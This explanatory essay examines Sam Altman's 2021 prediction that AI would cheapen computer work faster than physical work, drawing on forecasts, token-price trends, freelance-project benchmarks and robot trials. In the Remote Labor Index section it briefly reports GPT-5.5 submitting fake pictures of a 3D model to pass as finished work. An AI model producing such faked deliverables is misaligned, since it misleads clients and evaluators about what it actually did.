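# Sam Altman's 2021 prediction that AI would cheapen computer work before physical work

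## What Altman predicted, and when

In June 2021 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the artificial intelligence company OpenAI, predicted on Twitter that AI would lower the price of work done in front of a computer much faster than the price of work in the physical world. He added that most people, himself included, had expected the opposite. If he was right, programming and translation would get cheaper much faster than plumbing and cleaning.

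The exact day is less certain than the month. The date June 13, 2021 comes from an automated description of a screenshot in SwipeFile's *Sam Altman 2021 AI Prediction (it came true)* (2024), which also paraphrases the post. A screenshot shows the date in the time zone of whoever took it, so the post could be dated June 12 or June 14 elsewhere. The timing is consistent with a closely related argument Altman made on June 11 in a long interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times.

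OpenAI was much smaller then. It had started as a nonprofit, failed to get public funding, and switched to a structure that capped investors' profits, after which Microsoft invested a billion dollars. Its best-known product was GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. According to the interview transcript, *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power*, thousands of developers were using GPT-3 by mid-2021, and a newer version could follow plain instructions. A user could ask it to summarize a passage, translate it into French, or work through a small problem in a few steps. Altman called these tasks simple. Programming assistants built on the same kind of model were only starting to appear. Altman was therefore extrapolating from a system that could do short pieces of computer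 work passably, at a time when very few people were paying for any of it.

### Altman's other forecasts that year

Three other statements Altman made in 2021 make the post easier to interpret, partly because people tend to attribute details from them to the post.

On March 16, Altman (2021) predicted in *Moore's Law for Everything* that computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years. They would do assembly-line work within ten years and almost everything, including scientific discovery, in the decades after that. The five-year deadline fell in March 2026, and the ten-year deadline falls in March 2031. The title refers to the observation that computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman asked readers to imagine the prices of housing, education, food and clothing halving at that pace for decades. That is a fall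 of about 29 percent a year, or 97 percent over ten years.

The essay predicts that physical work will get cheaper too. Its main example is a house that robots build with solar power from materials they mine and refine nearby. Such a house would cost roughly as much as renting the robots, and the rent would fall if other robots made them. The June post adds a claim about which kind of work would get cheaper faster, though the March timetable had partly made that claim by putting legal documents ahead of the assembly line. The opposite expectation that Altman admitted to in June must therefore have been older than the essay. Altman (2022) wrote in *DALL•E 2* that about a decade earlier, the conventional view was that physical labor would go first.

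In the Klein interview, Altman said that training a model takes enormous amounts of capital, expertise and data, but that once the model exists, having it do one more piece of work costs close to nothing. A client might have paid an expert lawyer $1,000 an hour to answer a question, or a programmer $200 an hour, while a model might now answer it for a couple of cents of electricity. He argued that highly skilled, highly paid workers would then lose bargaining power, because customers could get the service elsewhere for far less.

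In the same conversation, Altman predicted that in ten years chatbots would work as experts in any field and go off to get things done. The industry now calls such systems agents, meaning language models that carry out a task over many steps by using software tools. He listed jobs that can all be done on a computer: drafting a contract, diagnosing a problem, booking a flight, making a film and helping to write a program. When Klein pressed him on how AI would make housing cheaper, Altman talked about remote work, which lets people leave expensive cities, and about new housing startups in places with friendlier politics. He did not mention the robot builders from his March essay. This is only one conversation, but his confidence seems to have been mostly about computer work.

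The third statement is the easiest to confuse with the June post. In September 2021 Altman wrote, again on Twitter, that the costs of intelligence and energy were on a path towards near-zero. He thought they would not get all the way there in the 2020s, but that by 2030 it would be clear they were going to. When he said in December 2023 that he was "feeling good about this prediction", he meant the September one, as Business Insider reported. In that post he gave a date and said where costs would end up, but he did not compare kinds of work. Cheap energy would help a factory or a delivery fleet at least as much as a translator, so evidence for the September prediction is not necessarily evidence for the June one.

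### What would count as being right

In the June post, Altman compares two rates of change. He doesn't say that computer work will become cheaper than physical work, or that physical work will stay expensive. If the price of computer work fell by 40 percent over five years and the price of physical work fell by 10 percent, the prediction would clearly have succeeded. If computer work instead fell by 5 percent and physical work rose by 25 percent, the gap would still be 30 points, but the prediction's success would be much less obvious. If prices in general also rose by 25 percent, the real price of physical work would be unchanged and that of computer work would be down about 24 percent. Most people would count that in Altman's favor, but only after correcting for inflation, which he doesn't mention in the post.

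They would also want to know why it happened. Altman's post attributes the difference to AI, but many other things move these prices. Employers can cut programmers' pay because they hired too many in a boom or found cheaper programmers abroad. Plumbers can charge more because few young people are learning the trade. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), a paper on how AI may affect work and other parts of society, points out that many countries face labor shortages and that two-thirds of the world's population lives where birth rates are below replacement. A shortage of workers could raise the price of nursing and construction for decades even without AI. To credit the prediction, one has to estimate how the two prices would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

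Altman set no deadline, so a skeptic can never show that the prediction failed, only that it hasn't come true yet. He also didn't say how much faster he meant by "much faster". The five and ten years in the March essay and the 2030 date in the September post are for his predictions about what machines will be able to do and about the cost of intelligence in general.

The most troublesome omission is a measure for judging the prediction. SwipeFile, for instance, calls it correct on the grounds that AI got good at writing, images and video faster than anyone foresaw. That is evidence of ability, but a machine can be good at a task and still expensive to run, or good and cheap to run while customers still pay what they paid before.

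### Three prices

"The price of work" can mean at least three things. Task cost is the cost of finishing one task to an acceptable standard, including checking the result and redoing failed attempts. Service price is what a customer pays for the service. A wage is what a worker earns for an hour or a year of work.

In a hypothetical example, a company needs a contract translated from German into English. An agency pays a translator $50 an hour for twelve hours of work, so the task cost is $600, and it charges the client $900. A year later, a language model produces the draft for well under a dollar, and the translator spends two hours checking and correcting it. The task cost falls by more than 80 percent, to about $100, though the translator still earns $50 an hour. The agency may also still charge $900, because the client wants somebody to answer for a mistranslated liability clause and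 has no reason to know how long the job took. In that case, the agency keeps the roughly $500 it saves.

This might not last. A rival agency could offer the same translation for $400, and then the service price would fall too. The translator also now needs six such contracts to fill the hours that one used to fill. If the extra contracts don't arrive, the translator still earns $50 an hour but earns less over the year. Some of the gain may not affect the market for translators at all. In the Klein interview, Altman gave the example of a traveler who speaks into a phone and hears the other language come out. Most such travelers could never have afforded an interpreter, so they can now get translation for almost nothing without any interpreter losing a customer.

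Klein raised a version of this problem at the time. He said people ask lawyers questions because they need answers, but also because they might get sued if the answer came from anyone else. Courts and regulators help decide when a client can safely rely on a machine's answer. Altman largely conceded the point and expected a hybrid, in which the client still goes to a human lawyer for the legal protection, and the lawyer works 10 or 100 times more efficiently without today's staff of researchers. Klein replied that this would mean less economic upheaval.

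Suppose a legal question used to take ten hours at $1,000 an hour, and a lawyer with AI can now answer it in one. If the lawyer keeps billing at the old hourly rate, the client pays $1,000 instead of $10,000, and the lawyer's hourly earnings don't change. If the lawyer quotes a fixed fee of $10,000 and clients accept it, the price stays the same and the lawyer's hourly earnings rise tenfold. The researchers lose their jobs either way. The electricity costs a couple of cents in both cases, but what the client pays and what the lawyer earns depend on competition, liability and how much more legal advice people buy when it gets cheaper.

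Altman has used all three meanings at different times, usually without saying which he meant. In the March essay, he predicted that the price of labor would fall toward zero, which is a claim about wages, and that goods would become cheaper because labor is a large part of what they cost to make. The lawyer and programmer comparison is about task cost, as is a later anecdote, reported by Fortune (2025), about AI finishing a coding task in five minutes that would once have taken an expert days. Altman said on the same occasion that OpenAI had cut the cost of a unit of intelligence more than tenfold each year for five years. But at a later company town hall, described in Futurism's *Big Spenders*, he predicted that AI would be "massively deflationary", which is a claim about the prices buyers pay. There he repeated the 2021 post's distinction between computer work, where progress had already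 been made, and robotics, where he thought it would come soon.

These predictions seem to assume that cheap machine work lowers wages and that cheaper labor lowers prices. Both steps are plausible, and I expect economists would accept most of this reasoning for the long run, given enough competition. But neither step is automatic, and they can take very different amounts of time. The June post could easily be right about the cost of tasks years before it is right about anything customers or workers would notice.

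### Two kinds of work

Computer work here means work whose inputs and outputs can all pass through a computer, such as programming, translation or bookkeeping. Physical work requires moving or handling things or people, as plumbing, driving, cleaning and nursing do. The distinction depends on whether the work could go through a computer, not on how the worker does it now, so a bookkeeper with a paper ledger is doing computer work. A taxi driver who uses an app is still doing physical work, because the driver has to move the passenger.

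The distinction applies most clearly to individual tasks, and most jobs combine many tasks. A nurse lifts patients, changes dressings and gives injections, but also writes up notes, answers messages and prepares the handover to the next shift. If the written work takes a quarter of the nurse's time, even software that did all of it perfectly would cut the labor needed per patient by at most a quarter. An architect can do drawings, specifications and permit applications on a computer, but only part of a site visit, for example by having a contractor with a camera show part of the building. If nine-tenths of the architect's hours go to computer work, AI could in principle remove nine-tenths of the labor, but somebody would still have to do the physical work that remains before the building goes up.

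*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* also divides employment into physical and nonphysical tasks, and predicts that the large effects of robots outside manufacturing will come perhaps five or more years after the effects of AI on purely digital work. This resembles Altman's prediction, but differs in that a five-year lag is compatible with physical work eventually getting cheaper just as fast, once robots are good enough. The gap between the two prices would then open, stay open for a while and close, so whether Altman was right would depend on the year in which somebody checked.

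## What people had expected, and why the order changed

Most of the evidence for what Altman used to expect comes from what he said later. In PowerfulJRE's *OpenAI CEO on Artificial Intelligence Changing Society*, a clip from Altman's 2023 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, he said that ten years earlier he would have expected AI to drive trucks, do factory work and operate heavy machinery first. After that it might do some cognitive work, but not what he considered really hard, such as proving new theorems or writing code. Creative jobs would go last, or perhaps never. By 2023 he thought the order was reversed, with creative work first, coding second, other cognitive work third and humanoid robots furthest off.

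Altman had reached a similar view by April 2022, when OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a system that makes pictures from written descriptions. He pointed out then that Copilot, a programming assistant, was still very far from writing a full program, while DALL-E 2 could produce a finished picture.

Altman's remarks from 2014 support half of his recollection. *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* (Jones, 2023) quotes him telling a Wall Street Journal conference that year that a computer doctor would be better at crunching the numbers, but that no computer was anywhere near good at cases that need judgment, creativity or empathy. He did think creative work was safe for the time being, but the quote doesn't show whether he expected truck drivers or accountants to be replaced first. He may also have been less certain than he later remembered. In a 2014 blog post, which readers on Hacker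 News have quoted, he wrote that people and machines would divide the work naturally if nobody ever figured out how to make computers creative.

### Forecasts from 2013 and 2016

The best-known forecast from that period, Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), estimated how likely it was that computers and robots could completely take over each of 702 American occupations. They worked with machine-learning researchers to label the 70 occupations they felt surest about by whether machines could do all of each occupation's tasks. They then took nine ratings of every occupation from a US Department of Labor database. Three ratings cover dexterity and cramped workspaces, two cover originality and artistic knowledge, and four cover social skills such as negotiating and caring for others. Frey and Osborne fitted a statistical model to the 70 labelled occupations and used it to estimate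 a probability for all 702 from their ratings.

Frey and Osborne tested the model by hiding half of the marks and having it predict them. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This test only measured whether the marks were consistent with the ratings. The model was trained to reproduce the opinions of a few researchers in 2013, so if they were wrong about creative work, its predictions would be too.

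Frey and Osborne concluded that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two. Here are some of their estimates:

| Computer work | Probability | Physical work | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 0.99 | Roofers | 0.90 |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 0.98 | Taxi drivers | 0.89 |
| Accountants and auditors | 0.94 | Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | Maids and housekeepers | 0.69 |
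| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | Plumbers | 0.35 |
| Software developers (applications) | 0.042 | Electricians | 0.15 |
| Writers and authors | 0.038 | Registered nurses | 0.009 |

Frey and Osborne expected automation to replace drivers, factory workers and office clerks in the same wave. They thought progress would then slow while engineers worked on perception and handling, whose difficulty protects repair trades, and that creative and social work would resist automation longest. Their estimates of the likelihood of automation ranged from almost zero to almost certain for both physical and computer work, so they did not forecast that physical work would be automated first.

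Frey and Osborne predicted that automation would most threaten low-paid workers with little education and least threaten well-paid ones. That prediction now looks like the weakest part of their paper, though they seem to have been unsure of it themselves. They gave software developers a 4 percent chance of being automated, yet elsewhere in the paper they wrote that software engineers' work might soon be largely automatable, and that algorithms might eventually learn to write programs from big databases of code. Language models later learned to program in roughly that way.

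The expectation that Altman described is easier to find among AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a May and June 2016 survey of researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 replied. Each estimated when AI would reach a random selection from 32 milestones.

Three of the milestones were physical. The median forecast was about 2022 for folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee, 2024 for assembling any LEGO set with general-purpose robot hardware, and 2028 for a two-legged robot beating the fastest human runners over five kilometers of city streets. The researchers expected three intellectual milestones much later. They predicted that AI would write a New York Times best-seller in about 2049, match the best entrants in the Putnam (a very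 hard mathematics contest for undergraduates) in 2050, and routinely prove theorems good enough for top journals in 2059.

AI passed the Putnam milestone about 25 years early. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best human scored 90. AI has also proved theorems that top journals would publish. However, mathematicians had usually posed the problem, and the theorem milestone requires the AI to come up with the theorem as well as prove it. The best-seller milestone is harder to judge because a book's sales depend on the author's name and the marketing as well as the writing.

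The laundry date passed with no such success. In 2025, Vox's *AI is coming for the laptop class* still described humanoid robots as far below human level at tasks like folding laundry. The LEGO date also passed without a general-purpose robot that could build any set from its instructions. The race, the only one of the three that doesn't depend on a robot's hands, isn't due until 2028.

But these six milestones make the researchers look more wrong than they were. They also expected AI to write simple Python programs by about 2024 and a good high-school history essay by 2026, but not to outperform surgeons until 2053. They seem to have ranked tasks by how much skill a person needs, whether or not the task was physical. Only 27 to 45 people answered each of the six questions, and Grace and colleagues found that the wording of a question changed the dates people gave. *Forecasting AI Progress*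 (2022) reports that in a follow-up survey in late 2019, researchers gave earlier dates for several near-term milestones than they had before.

### People who expected otherwise

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to get a computer to play checkers or take an intelligence test at an adult's level, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who used to run Google's business in China, applied the point to jobs in *AI Superpowers* (2018). He expected algorithms to threaten many white-collar workers sooner than robots threatened blue-collar ones, though he counted creative jobs among the safer ones.

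In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2019), Michael Webb, then a graduate student at Stanford, measured how far the text of patents for a technology overlapped with descriptions of the tasks in each job. He treated jobs with more overlap as more exposed to that technology. Low-wage jobs were most exposed to robotics, middle-wage jobs to ordinary software and high-wage jobs to AI. In Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*, researchers who used this method named programmers, financial managers, market research specialists and management analysts among the most affected. Kearns reported the idea in the business press in November 2019, 19 months before Altman's post, in *Watch Out Finance, Business, Tech Workers. Artificial Intelligence Is Coming*.

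Patents are only indirect evidence, because they describe what inventors hope a machine will do. Webb's measure also doesn't show whether AI would reach financial managers before robots reached cleaners, or which service would get cheaper faster. The Brookings researchers singled out managers and analysts because those jobs involve a lot of prediction. They weren't thinking of machines that write reports and computer programs, so they were partly right, but not for the reason they gave.

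Altman wasn't the first to warn office workers. Frey and Osborne had put clerks near the top of their list of jobs at risk of automation eight years earlier, and people could already read in the news that programmers were next. His post was more unusual in comparing the two kinds of work by price and predicting a large gap. It is fair to say that most experts expected AI to make physical work cheaper before writing or mathematics, but not before bookkeeping.

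### Easy for people, hard for machines

Explanations of the order usually start with Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning tasks people find hard are often easier for machines than the perception and movement people find easy. Moravec explained this by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them so good at it that people don't notice the effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people are bad at it, and a machine doesn't have to be very good to compete.

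A plumber who replaces a valve under a sink has to find it in poor light behind a row of bottles, reach around a pipe, feel whether the thread has caught, and stop turning before something cracks. In 2013, Frey and Osborne listed the problems robots had with this kind of work. Robots had trouble picking out objects in clutter, handling small variations on the same task, and noticing when they had dropped something and recovering from it. Engineers also struggled to build soft hands that could feel what they touched.

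One objection to Moravec's paradox is that it mostly reflects which problems researchers chose to study. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as moving a box along a straight line, and many are hard for both, such as predicting next year's exchange rates. Researchers have little reason to study the first kind and little success to report on the second, which leaves the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. If we look only at those tasks, the ones people find easy will always be the ones machines find hard. Nobody has checked whether the pattern holds across a representative sample of all tasks.

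The paradox also doesn't fit the history of language. People find ordinary conversation about as easy as walking, and computers were terrible at it for decades. As late as 2013, Frey and Osborne wrote that chat programs had failed to convince the judges of an annual contest that they were human. If tasks that are easy for people were reliably hard for machines, conversation should have stayed hard, as plumbing has. The paradox describes the problem with robots quite well, but it can't explain why language stopped being a problem for machines while movement remained one.

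### Records of text and records of movement

The difference in data explains this better. A language model is first trained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, a stage called pre-training. To predict well, it has to learn grammar, facts, styles of argument and the conventions of programming languages, and it can then do many tasks it wasn't separately trained for. People had already written the text and code for their own purposes and put much of it online. Nobody had made a comparable record of manual work, and even a video of a plumber doesn't record how hard the plumber grips the wrench.

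OpenAI ran into this problem itself. Between 2017 and 2019 it built a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. According to Vox, the hand succeeded 20 to 60 percent of the time, depending on how scrambled the cube was. Wojciech Zaremba, who led the robotics team, said in Gradient Dissent's *What could make AI conscious?* that the team had hoped to get very far with data the system generated and with reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries things and adjusts to a score. He had come to believe that pre-training made a model smarter at about a hundredth of the cost, but robotics had no suitable data for it.

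OpenAI gave up on robotics research in October 2020, according to a company statement in Slashdot's *OpenAI Disbands Its Robotics Research Team* (2021), but the news only came out in July 2021. When Altman made his prediction in June 2021, the company had already moved its robotics team to other projects. He had unusually good evidence that robotics was hard, but he also ran a company that had just chosen to focus on computer work. If enough laboratories make the same choice, computer work will get cheaper first partly because more researchers are working on it.

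Zaremba's account gives this objection some support. He said OpenAI would probably have continued if it had been a robotics company, and that he still believed in the approach. He also didn't think data was the only obstacle. A word carries a lot of information in a few bits, while a few frames of video take orders of magnitude more computing. A robot's model would also probably have to be huge and still react in real time. He preferred fields with one or two unsolved problems to a field with several.

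Since then researchers have tested whether robots improve with more data as language models did. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin, Hu and colleagues collected more than 40,000 human demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. Performance in unfamiliar places rose roughly as a power law with the number of places and objects in the training data, so each doubling brought a fairly predictable improvement. Extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping much. Four people could collect enough data in one afternoon, using varied places and objects, for robots to succeed about 90 percent of the time on two tasks in new surroundings.

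This result is encouraging for robotics, and it suggests that the shortage of data is partly a matter of money. But each robot in the experiment learned a single task, while a language model learns to translate, summarize and program from the same text. A robot that fails one time in ten also needs a person nearby. And since variety matters most, people have to keep taking equipment to new kitchens and warehouses, whereas much of the text used to train language models was free.

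### Copies and mistakes

Once a company has trained a language model, millions of customers can use it through computers and phones they already own. A company with a good cleaning robot has to make and deliver another one for each building, and repair it when a motor wears out. Hardware also gets cheaper more slowly. Frey and Osborne cited an estimate that robot prices had been falling by about 10 percent a year. At that rate, a $100,000 robot would cost about $35,000 after ten years. If prices halved every two years, as Altman imagined in his March 2021 essay, it would cost about $3,000.

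Expensive hardware can't be the whole explanation, though. In 2013 a company could buy Baxter, a general-purpose robot with two arms, for $22,000. If Baxter worked two shifts a day, or about 4,000 hours a year, and lasted three years, the purchase price would come to less than $2 an hour, before repairs and electricity. But the robot could do little beyond picking things up and moving them. A skill one robot has learned is also software, so a company can copy it to every robot of the same design.

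Running more copies of a language model also costs money, since every use takes chips and electricity. *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) excerpts a June 2025 essay in which Altman expected the cost of intelligence to approach the cost of electricity only eventually, as companies automate the production of data centers. He dated agents that do real cognitive work to 2025 and robots that do real-world tasks to perhaps 2027, so he doesn't seem to think hardware will hold robots back for long.

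Mistakes are also often easier to correct in computer work. If a model writes a bad paragraph, the user can delete it. If it writes a program that doesn't work, a test can catch the error before customers see it, and the model can try again twenty times in a few minutes. A robot that drops a tray of glasses can't undo it, and a self-driving truck may not get a second attempt. This also affects training, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and real robots make them slowly and break things.

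But the harm a mistake can do depends more on the task than on whether it is physical. If an agent sends a payment to the wrong account or deletes a company's only copy of its records, the mistake is hard to undo. A robot that folds a shirt badly can shake it out and start again, yet robots still missed the 2022 date for laundry. The harm from mistakes probably explains a good deal about trucking, where Altman admitted to Rogan that people had been wrong about the speed of change, but it explains very little about the delay in laundry robots.

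Employers can also change physical work to suit the robot. Frey and Osborne gave the example of Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012. Kiva put bar-code stickers on warehouse floors so that its robots could find their way around. Builders do something similar when they assemble parts of a house in a factory, where the weather and the layout don't change. With these approaches, a robot doesn't need to see or move as well as a person does, but the owner must be able to rearrange the workplace. They therefore help much more in a warehouse than with plumbing repairs in someone's home.

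## What it costs to have a machine do the work

AI companies charge for language models by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word. They publish these prices, so the machine's share of the cost of a computer task is fairly easy to track. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, took the scores that leading models had reached on six tests over three years and measured how quickly the price of matching each score fell. The price of matching GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. At that rate, an answer that cost a dollar would cost 2.5 cents a year later. The prices of matching other scores fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year.

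The measurements cover April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. The fastest falls came in the last year of that period, and Epoch AI wasn't sure they would continue. Altman's figure of more than tenfold a year is plausible because it is near the bottom of this range, but it is a company's claim about its own products.

Customers usually move to better models instead of continuing to buy 2023-level ability, so the prices they see fall more slowly than the price of that ability. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or a little less than threefold per year. Prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Both rates are still faster than the two-year halving Altman had in mind in March 2021.

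Harder tasks also use more tokens. A model usually writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers a difficult question, and the customer pays for that text too. An agent also rereads the record of its work before each new step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the agent reads 55,000 tokens over a 10-step task and about 5 million over a 100-step task. A task ten times as long could then cost about ninety times as much. Companies charge less for text the model has already read, which reduces the difference but doesn't remove it.

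In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also found that the price of achieving a fixed score fell very fast, but they argued that much of the progress on advanced tests was only possible with more expensive models. They cite an earlier estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold per year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder contest. This difference would be expected if harder problems need more reasoning, though two tests are too few to establish a rule.

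Electricity is a very small part of the cost. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, which costs about a two-hundredth of a cent at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. But an average query is a short question, and a finished building design or a tested program is a much bigger job.

### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on finished work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built this test from 240 projects, which they collected mostly by paying experienced freelancers on Upwork for copies of work they had already done. The projects include architecture, product design, video, audio production, game development and data analysis. For each, the freelancer supplied the client's brief, the input files, the finished product, and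 the time and money it took. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages were 28.9 hours and $632.60, or about $22 an hour.

An agent gets the brief and the files and has to complete the whole project. Three judges then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The judges agreed about 94 percent of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work passes.

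In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced passing work on 2.5 percent of the projects. The judges found poor quality in about 46 percent of the deliverables, missing parts in 36 percent, and corrupted files in about 18 percent. One video ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The agents did best at sound effects, logos, reports and code for interactive charts.

Mazeika and colleagues also defined a measure of how far AI lowers the cost of the whole bundle, which they call autoflation:

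Autoflation = 1 − (cost of the bundle using the cheapest acceptable method for each project) ÷ (cost of the bundle using only freelancers)

Suppose a bundle has three projects that cost $100, $200 and $700, and an agent can do only the $200 one, for $10. The bundle now costs $810 instead of $1,000, so autoflation is 19 percent. If an agent fails at a project, the formula treats the agent's cost as infinite and uses the freelancer's price.

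Autoflation was close to zero in 2025. Manus completed projects worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 percent. This is lower than its 2.5 percent automation rate because it succeeded on cheaper projects. Even if the tested agents had all completed different projects for free, autoflation would have been under 5 percent.

The measure also understates the cost of using AI, because it leaves out failed attempts and the work of finding out which attempts failed. A real client would pay for both, since they don't know in advance which projects the agent can do.

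Scores have risen a lot since then. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that by July 2026 AI company Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent. US export controls interrupted the Fable 5 test after 218 projects, but the model would have scored 14.6 percent even if it had failed all the remaining ones. Both companies have released stronger models since.

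Part of the improvement came from spending more on each project. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. If every run had used its full budget, Fable 5 would have cost about $930 per acceptable project, more than the average freelancer charged, and Opus 4.8 about $600. The runs may have cost much less than the limit, but these figures exclude the cost of the human judges.

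Replacing those judges with AI didn't work. 新智元 reports that automated judges overestimated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which a judge could catch only by opening the model and inspecting its shape.

Agents do much better on smaller pieces of work. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that by 2025 models had come close to human quality on GDPval, an OpenAI test of tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web research and administration. But a company that buys a finished project needs all the pieces to fit together.

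*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models met 65 percent of the grading criteria on average. That doesn't save 65 percent of the labor, because somebody still has to find what is missing and fix it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round with the newest models, in which none of six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

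### Why reliability matters more than token prices

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimates of how often agents finish the company's research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so some of the increase may not come from better agents.

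These rates make it possible to estimate what a task costs when a person has to step in after a failure:

Expected cost = AI run + checking + (1 − success rate) × human cost

In this example, a task costs $600 when a person does it. An agent's attempt costs $20, and checking it takes $50 of a reviewer's time. If the agent succeeds 46 percent of the time and a person does the task whenever it fails, the expected cost is $20 + $50 + 0.54 × $600, or $394, a saving of 34 percent. The dollar figures here and in the table, including the $50 for checking in every row, are illustrative. The success rates are OpenAI's.

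| Case | AI run | Success rate | Expected cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20 | 46% | $394 | 34% |
| Tokens ten times cheaper | $2 | 46% | $376 | 37% |
| Higher success rate | $20 | 79% | $196 | 67% |
| Lower success rate | $20 | 25% | $520 | 13% |

A tenfold fall in token prices, which Altman would expect within a year, adds only three percentage points to the saving, while raising the success rate from 46 to 79 percent nearly doubles it. Most of the remaining cost is human labor after a failure, which cheaper tokens don't directly reduce.

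Cheap tokens can still reduce the expected cost indirectly. If a second attempt also had a 46 percent chance of success, trying twice before calling in a person would lower it to about $283. The real saving would be smaller, because a model that fails at a task once is more likely to fail at it again. The second agent in the Remote Labor Index runs similarly uses cheap tokens to improve the work.

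Using an agent looks less worthwhile for small tasks. If a person could do the task for $100, and running the agent and checking its work still cost $70, the expected cost at a 46 percent success rate would be $124, more than having the person do it from the start. This calculation also assumes that a failed attempt is worthless and that the reviewer catches every failure. A half-finished program can save time for whoever finishes it, but a mistake that the reviewer misses can cost far more than $600.

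Cheaper tokens don't necessarily reduce total spending. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of AI per day in October 2026, 62 percent more than in September. Over 250 working days, that would be $600,000. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and its researchers may be getting much more done, so the increase isn't evidence that each task became more expensive.

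### What robots cost and what they can do

Machines made a lot of physical work cheaper long before 2021. A welding robot repeats one movement thousands of times a day, so a manufacturer can spread the cost of buying and programming it over many parts. Most robots are still pre-programmed or remotely controlled for narrow, repetitive work, according to Parada (2026) in the Google DeepMind announcement *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. Those savings didn't come from language models, so they don't count for or against Altman's prediction. Newer AI might lower the cost of physical work that varies from one time to the next.

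The robot itself may not be the biggest expense. A robot five times the price of Baxter, the two-armed model from 2013, would cost about $9 an hour if it ran two shifts a day for three years, not counting repairs and electricity. That would be competitive with many wages if the robot could do a person's job without help.

Running the AI that controls a robot can cost more than paying a person to do the same task. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot for Toloka, a company that sells data for training AI. The model chose the robot's movements based on camera images. On the harder of two object-selection tests, the robot succeeded 90 percent of the time with the model and 30 percent with conventional control software. Each attempt with the model cost about $5. If a person earning $20 an hour could pick out the object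 in ten seconds, the labor would cost about 6 cents.

The most impressive workplace result comes from Google DeepMind. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a new model for controlling robots. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96 percent of the time. This was a proof of concept, and Google didn't disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line (凤凰网科技, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026).

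A 4 percent failure rate can be expensive on a production line. If the robot attempted one task a minute, it would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift, and someone would have to be nearby to deal with each failure. The same model was less reliable on other tasks. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), it closed the lid of a toolbox 93 percent of the time, took a hanging cup down and put it on a table 75 percent of the time, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52 percent of the time. The previous model succeeded 0, 29 and 0 percent of the time on these tasks.

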